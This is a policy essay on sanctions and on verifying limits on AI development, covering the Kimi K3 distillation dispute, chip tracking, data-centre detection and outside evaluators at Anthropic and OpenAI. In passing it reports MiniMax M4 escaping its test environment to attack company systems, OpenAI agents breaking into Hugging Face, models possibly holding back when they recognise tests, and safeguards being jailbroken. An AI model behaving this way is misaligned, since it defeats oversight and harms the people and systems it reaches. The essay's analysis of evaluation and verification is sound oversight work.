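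### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, a foreign government could still hope to influence the release of the weights.

The US government used that time to accuse Moonshot of copying. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers "because of this theft" if their models turned out to copy American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, a leading Anthropic model, to develop K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen reported in *US accuses Chinas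 Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* that Bessent then said he was considering both a trade blacklist and sanctions.

Moonshot had already rejected the rumours. On 21 July its business chief, Huang Zhenxin, attributed K3's performance to original work on its design and training method, according to UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also objected that the distillation claims lacked evidence.

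The accusation is plausible but unproven. In February, months before Fable came out, Anthropic had said that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That may show a habit, but it isn't evidence about K3. Fable had been out for only about five weeks when K3 appeared, and for nearly three of those weeks a US order barred foreigners from using it. That left little time for large-scale copying, though it doesn't rule out some use of Fable late in K3's training.

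China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, made a similar point about timing in its reply on 27 July. It called the American charges "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows the ministry denying the practice while arguing that it was common in both countries.

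Moonshot published the weights the same day. This doesn't show that threats can't stop a release, because Bessent and Kratsios had accused the company of past theft and hadn't asked it to keep the weights private. Moonshot had no clear reason to expect that withholding the weights would spare it from sanctions, since that would not have undone the alleged theft.

American officials were also worried about K3's cyber abilities, but they handled that concern separately. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first test, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 cases on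 average. In the second, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the attack once in ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

Better safeguards would have only partly solved the problem. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI warned that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

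Each kind of rule would have treated K3 differently. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, so the earlier formula for estimating compute should count only those weights. If Moonshot trained K3 on 20 trillion tokens, a figure Huang mentioned when describing the training method, the main training run took about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Rule | Would K3 have broken it? |
|---|---|
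| Training compute capped at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Probably not |
| Training compute capped at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Probably, by a small margin |
| Must never complete the simulated network attack | Yes, once in ten attempts |
| Must never gain full control in the browser test | No |
| No distillation without permission | Yes, if the White House is right |
| No publication of weights before an official test | No, because the test came four days earlier |

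The rule against distillation is the only one that resembles the government's stated complaint, and it has little to do with danger. It would punish a developer for making a harmless model by distillation but not for building a dangerous one independently. MiniMax reported, for example, that M4 escaped its test environment during development and attacked the company's own systems. That risk doesn't depend on whether M4's training data came from another company's model.

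### What followed by December

Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department had publicly listed Moonshot by early December. One drawback of carrying out the threat was that many American companies use Chinese models. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Chinese models made up at least 30% of enterprise use each week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Within days of the accusation, 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter against sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. Digital Trends reported that Anthropic and Amazon had not signed.

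The government mostly turned to other measures. On 8 September three US security agencies advised American developers on how to defend their models against distillation, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). An editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* had recommended something similar in July, because governments can't stop software at the border. The Business Times reported that a source told Reuters the defences had slowed Moonshot's development and that the company had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A conduct rule that protects only some developers may therefore just shift the copying to other developers' models.

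The State Department's October sanctions over stolen trade secrets concerned Google's files, not K3. It is unclear whether the trade-secrets law could apply to distillation, since the answers a model gives to customers are not obviously secret.

The Department of Homeland Security then ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. According to Steptoe, the order also covers tools that others built on DeepSeek's open code, and government vendors must keep DeepSeek out of their own systems. The order shows that a government can restrict the use of published software by organisations that depend on government business, even though it can't recall the copies. But the main justification for the order was that DeepSeek may send data to servers in China, which a copy running entirely on an American server need not do.

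Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model in late October and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). MiniMax made a similar choice with M4 and planned to hold back the weights for a few weeks of safety reviews. A government using sanctions to reduce danger could have rewarded these steps, but the November limit on overseas computing, the measure that hurt Moonshot most, made no exception for them.

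### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

A government may be willing to sanction software but lack the legal power to do so. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace who withdraws what. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions covered the addresses of the programs that run the service. In 2020 the developers had given up the power to change or switch off the most important of these programs.

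Six Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in their favour. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. It also noted that anyone with an internet connection, including the North Korean hackers, could still use them despite the sanctions. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025 but kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on it.

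The code could never have qualified for sanctions relief, because nobody controls the programs and so nobody can change what they do. Semenov could petition for removal from the sanctions list, but he couldn't stop the programs.

Kimi K3 is a different legal case, because Moonshot is a company with assets, customers and plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot also keeps some control over the published model through its licence. A company that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, American companies could no longer legally make that agreement. GLM-5.2 has a much more permissive licence, which gives its developer less control over the model, so sanctioning the developer would do less to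 restrict the model's use.

The ruling binds courts in only three states, and courts elsewhere may rule differently. But the same act also stops the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, though it is unsettled whether published weights qualify.

### A closer comparison: biological weapons

A trained model is more like a biological weapon than a bomb. A single vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock, so destroying the stock achieves little if someone keeps a vial. The equipment is also hard to classify, since the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax.

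The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. Both objections would also apply to inspections of AI developers.

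One American law avoids some of the difficulty by penalising use instead of possession. Under a 1991 act, a country that uses chemical or biological weapons faces a first round of sanctions. A harsher round follows after three months unless the country has stopped, given reliable assurances and allowed inspections. The United States applied the act to Russia in 2018, after the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England. Russia denied responsibility and did not meet the conditions, so the second round followed in 2019. The conditions were clear, but the sanctions did not persuade Russia to accept them. Sanctions under a similar law on AI would also come too late if the first use caused a catastrophe.

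The comparison is too pessimistic about detection. In 1995 UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme partly by tracing its purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than growth medium. Detection will get harder if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

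## How compliance with limits on AI could be verified

A government that imposes sanctions needs enough evidence of a breach to persuade other governments, banks and suppliers to act before it restores a penalty, and enough evidence of compliance to justify giving up leverage before it grants relief. Inspectors can prove a breach by finding an illegal data centre, but finding nothing is strong evidence of compliance only if they would probably have found a violation had there been one. Iraq ran into this problem when it could not prove that it had disarmed.

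### How often an alarm is true

Suppose 100 developers accept a limit on AI and ten of them cheat. As in the earlier example, inspectors catch 70% of cheats and wrongly accuse 10% of honest developers, so they accuse seven cheats and nine honest developers. Only 44% of the accusations are true, and a sender that punished everyone accused would punish more honest developers than cheats. If inspectors cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and still caught 70% of cheats, about 89% of accusations would be true.

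Inspectors can also combine methods. The table is based on the assumption that the errors of two methods are independent. The last column gives the highest value a target can place on the capability and still comply, if sanctions cost 100 and the chance of relief is 60%.

| How inspectors decide | Cheats caught | Honest parties accused | Alarms that are true | Highest value at which the target complies |
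|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 70% | 10% | 44% | 36 |
| One method with fewer false alarms | 70% | 1% | 89% | 41 |
| Two methods, either one enough | 91% | 19% | 35% | 43 |
| Two methods, both required | 49% | 1% | 84% | 29 |
| One method, then an inspection that confirms 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones | 67% | 0.2% | 97% | 40 |

Imposing a penalty when either alarm goes off deters cheating best, but about two-thirds of the accusations are false, and other governments would soon stop enforcing penalties based on them. Requiring both alarms makes accusations believable, but a target that values the capability at 30 would then cheat. The best compromise is to use a cheap method to decide when to carry out a thorough inspection, and to impose penalties only on the basis of that inspection.

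How strongly a pass indicates compliance depends mainly on the share of cheats that inspectors catch. In the original example, 84 developers pass and three of them are cheats, so passing cuts the chance that a developer is cheating from 10% to about 4%. If inspectors caught only 15% of cheats, as in the earlier case of a hidden copy of a model, passing would cut the chance only to 9.5%, and a sender that granted sanctions relief for a pass would be doing so on almost no evidence of compliance.

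### Three questions of rising difficulty

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Copyable software adds a further problem, so a sender could ask three questions:

- Is declared hardware doing what its owner says?
- Does the target have hardware that it has not declared?
- Does a forbidden model exist anywhere, on any computer?

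Inspectors checking declared hardware know which building to visit and how many chips should be there, but to find undeclared hardware they would have to search a whole country. To rule out the existence of a forbidden model, they would have to search every storage drive in the world.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and shipping records | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Forged papers, resales, chips sold before the registry began | Records exist, but no central registry |
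| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in transit or switched off | Prototype on Nvidia's H100; Nvidia is developing its own |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites with heavy cooling and steady demand | Most sites below about 10 megawatts | Usable for large sites |
| On-site inspections | Chips, serial numbers and cables | Sites nobody has declared or found | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
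| Re-running jobs and tapping networks | What a declared cluster computed | Work done on other clusters | Research and designs |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Records of a chip's activity | Older chips and chips that someone has tampered with | Basic features are common; versions secure against states are not |
| Tests of models | What the model on display can do | Other models, and abilities the tests fail to bring out | Usable now, with weak assurance |
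| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | What people know or have written down | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, with unknown detection rates |

Baker and colleagues group the strongest verification methods into six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. They think any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, but they expect cheaters to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers solve many open problems.

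### Keeping track of chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder probably belongs to identifiable owners too, but on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal which building it is in.

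American export filings record what left the country but don't show what a data centre holds today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chip serial numbers. An official would pick chips from the registry at random, and their owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had secretly moved 5% of its 10,000 chips abroad, a request for 50 chips would include at least one missing chip about 92% of the time. Returning a few chips should cause little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults.

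A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres of cable away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a roundabout route also causes delay. Each chip identifies itself with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A cheat could also use unusually fast private lines to make a distant chip look closer, or take over one of the servers.

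Researchers have tried a basic version of location checks on H100 chips, and Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

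On-site inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers against the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as deployable now, though it needs many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers took the place of servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted in advance and confirm that the machines run.

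Video inspections cost less than visits in person, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre. To make faking harder, an auditor can give staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can also be placed in view of one another, so that tampering with one is visible on another. The American export office has too few staff to carry out these inspections itself, and the United States has no system for accrediting private auditors to do so.

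### Checking what a declared cluster computed

An inspector can see that 10,000 chips are running, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and the verifier re-runs a sample to check the log. The verifier then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would have been enough for a violation.

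Small errors in accounting for chip use add up over time. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If power meters and re-run jobs leave 5% of that unexplained, the gap is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. Over a year, the gap reaches about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough to train the 100-billion-weight model in the example above.

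Re-running a job also isn't fully conclusive, because AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice. A verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide information in them. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, and on how to estimate the power a legitimate job should use.

In some data centres it may be easier to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Answering a customer requires sending only a few kilobytes of text. In a simple version of training spread over many sets, each set would have to exchange updates for every weight at every step, or about 200 gigabytes per step for a model with 100 billion weights. The slow connections would therefore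 allow ordinary use but make a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so the limit on connection speed would have to become stricter.

Other proposals put the verifier's tools inside or beside the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, with an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, still described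 such mechanisms as proposals.

Rival states may also distrust the secure processor itself, because its maker could have built in a secret flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of hardware checks which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Some such flaws can't be repaired once the chip is in use.

Offline licensing of chips would work almost like an automatic snapback of sanctions. A chip would run only while it had a valid licence, so an authority could stop it by refusing to renew the licence. The authority could then easily withdraw sanctions relief given as computing power, without a vote or a naval blockade. It would also have great power over the target's economy, and a government might refuse to buy chips that its rival could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action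 through such a mechanism.

### Testing the model itself

Verifying a limit on dangerous capabilities requires testing the model, and the verifier first has to know that it is testing the right one, because a developer could present a harmless version and use another. One option is to run the test in a protected area of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides, and to check that the weights there match the weights in everyday use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-funded state.

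Even when testers have the right AI system, tests can prove a breach but give much weaker evidence of compliance. If the system completes a forbidden cyberattack, it clearly has the capability. If it doesn't, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the system may have recognised the test and held back. Nobody knows the detection rate of these tests well enough to use it in the model above.

### Searching for hidden data centres

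Large data centres are visible from space because they need large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what an outsider could see at data centres of different sizes. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The training times below assume the same chip speed as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
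|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

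The evidence that data centres below about 10 megawatts are hard to detect comes mainly from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site can disguise it, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

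Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Getting the records also requires help from the local utility, which a cheating government could forbid. Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites, but the same government could close its airspace.

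How easily violations can be detected depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban training runs above thresholds from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a site would need about 8,000 chips to break the limit within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can find. The chips in a single container could exceed a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in ten months.

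As AI training becomes more efficient, smaller sites can reach the same capability, which makes hidden sites harder to find. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after about 15 months a site with 1,000 chips could reach in ten months a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and satellites would probably miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites does. Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer to track chips and their suppliers rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

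Whistleblowers may reveal violations that satellites miss, and they need no new technology to do so. A single engineer may know about a hidden site, a false log and an undeclared model. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87% with 200 members and 18% with 20. In practice, members' decisions to report aren't independent, because a government can pick loyal staff and threaten their families. A project that uses AI for more of its work would also need fewer people who might report it.

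Interviews can expose contradictions between staff members' accounts, but only if some staff can't keep up a lie. National intelligence agencies can search without the target's permission, but they may be unwilling to show other governments how they got their information. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human methods unclear.

### What relief could depend on

Sanctions relief can sensibly depend on how the target uses its declared hardware, because the sender can observe that use and withdraw the relief. The target can name its data centres, admit inspectors, and keep logs for the verifier to sample. An honest target has a good chance of passing these checks. The sender could then allow those data centres to buy or rent chips, and revoke that permission if the logs don't match the meter readings.

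A target cannot prove that it has no hidden hardware, but it can hand over purchase records for its chips, explain any missing ones and admit inspectors to suspicious sites at short notice. Sanctions relief could depend on that cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, so the sender could act even if inspectors had not found hidden chips.

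The search would be most important when a country joins. If all new chips go to monitored sites from then on, a hidden stock can't grow, and it becomes less useful as newer chips appear. Inspecting only declared sites can miss secret ones. The IAEA's routine inspections in the 1980s concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Afterwards, the agency began to assess each country's activities as a whole.

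Making sanctions relief conditional on a target having no forbidden model would fail, because the target cannot prove this, just as it cannot prove that it has deleted a model. The agreement could still penalise the target if a forbidden model were found later. Deterrence would be weak because it would depend on chance discoveries and informers, but the sender would not have granted relief in return for an unproven claim.

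### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Closer inspection puts more of the target's secrets at risk. Model weights can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a portable drive, and the inspector may work for a rival government. Code, training data and customers' messages are sensitive too. The United States cited a similar risk when it rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001.

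Most technical proposals try to let a verifier check a fact without seeing the information behind it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It copies everything that passes and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what they contain. The verification then takes place in four steps:

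1. The verifier receives and stores the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the original data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, where the verifier can't read them directly.
4. The facility checks that the data match the fingerprints, that the declared computation would really have produced them, and that it was allowed.

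Inspectors need to check only a sample of records, even at a very busy data centre. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The design also has to stop both sides from sending hidden messages. An operator could hide information in the timing of its data or in unused parts of the address labels, so the device evens out the timing and rewrites the labels. The operator must be able to confirm that the verifier receives only fingerprints. An optical splitter sends the operator a copy of the same light signal, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

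The device is meant to keep a model produced by a forbidden training run from leaving the data centre unnoticed through the cable. It would not stop the training run itself, and it relies on guards or cameras to stop anyone from carrying out a drive. The 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues presents only a design. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The design develops an earlier idea called a digital perimeter, which Ben Harack and colleagues set out in a 2025 Oxford University report on verification.

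The secure facility may be harder to arrange than the device. Both governments must believe that it runs the agreed checks and leaks nothing, even though one of them may have made its chips. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They suggest that physical access, through cameras and inspectors who can visit at any time, can often replace missing technology. Such access makes early verification possible, but it sacrifices the secrecy that the devices were supposed to protect.

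Secrecy also limits how a sender can use the result. If only the verifier and people inside a sealed facility have seen the evidence, other governments have to take the finding on trust, and a penalty that needs their cooperation may fail. AI companies have already had the same problem internally.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public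 without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The work of these evaluators is the closest thing so far to a trial of AI inspections with real access. But they assess risk rather than compliance with a legal limit, and no government has tied a sanction to their findings.

METR began its first reviews under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July,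 mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, but they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

If the detection rate is unknown, a favourable review can't show that a developer deserves sanctions relief. A favourable finding that rests on a model's limited abilities may also no longer hold when the next model appears, so the party imposing sanctions would need a new assessment before each major release.

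More access gave evaluators more evidence, but the public could not see much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown rivals how to speed up too.

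The access still led to a finding that was awkward for the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A government could demand to see the unredacted evidence in private, much as OFAC relies on classified intelligence. That would be enough for a penalty it can impose alone, but less useful for one that needs allies' support, since they would have to accept the conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it.

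OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms differ widely.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
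|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
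| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This last rule helps verification because it stops a company from making missing evidence look like a finding of no problems.

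OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics said the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

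thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap is more important for a sanctions scheme, because such a check would be the closest equivalent to checking compliance with a treaty. Companies also choose their own evaluators, whereas an inspectorate would need the right to enter companies without their consent.

Interviews depend on employees feeling safe to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they had shared information during outside work on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the contact for two evaluators who investigated OpenAI's worst known incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

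The Hugging Face investigation was also short of time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Inspectors checking the logs of a large data centre would probably need similar help. They would have to measure how often their AI tools missed breaches or reported false ones before a government could base a sanction on the results.

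## The US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a danger, but they can't order a company to act on it. The US Commerce Department gave such an order in June 2026, restricting access to two of Anthropic's models. It negotiated with the company over safeguards and lifted the restriction after 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

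### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, reports that officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

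At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

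| Date | What the Commerce Department did | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No restriction yet | Selected partners | The public |
| 12 June | Required a licence for every foreign person | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exempted listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement for both models | Approved US organisations | No customers until the next day |
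| 1 July | No further step | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public, with stricter safeguards |

Even the partial relief of 26 June was easy to withdraw. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The final letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. This power works like a snapback, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria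 for using it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the order.

### What the government never published

It is unclear what rule, if any, Anthropic had broken. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but it expressly did not require a licence. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had released Fable before the government set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But waiting for the clearinghouse was voluntary.

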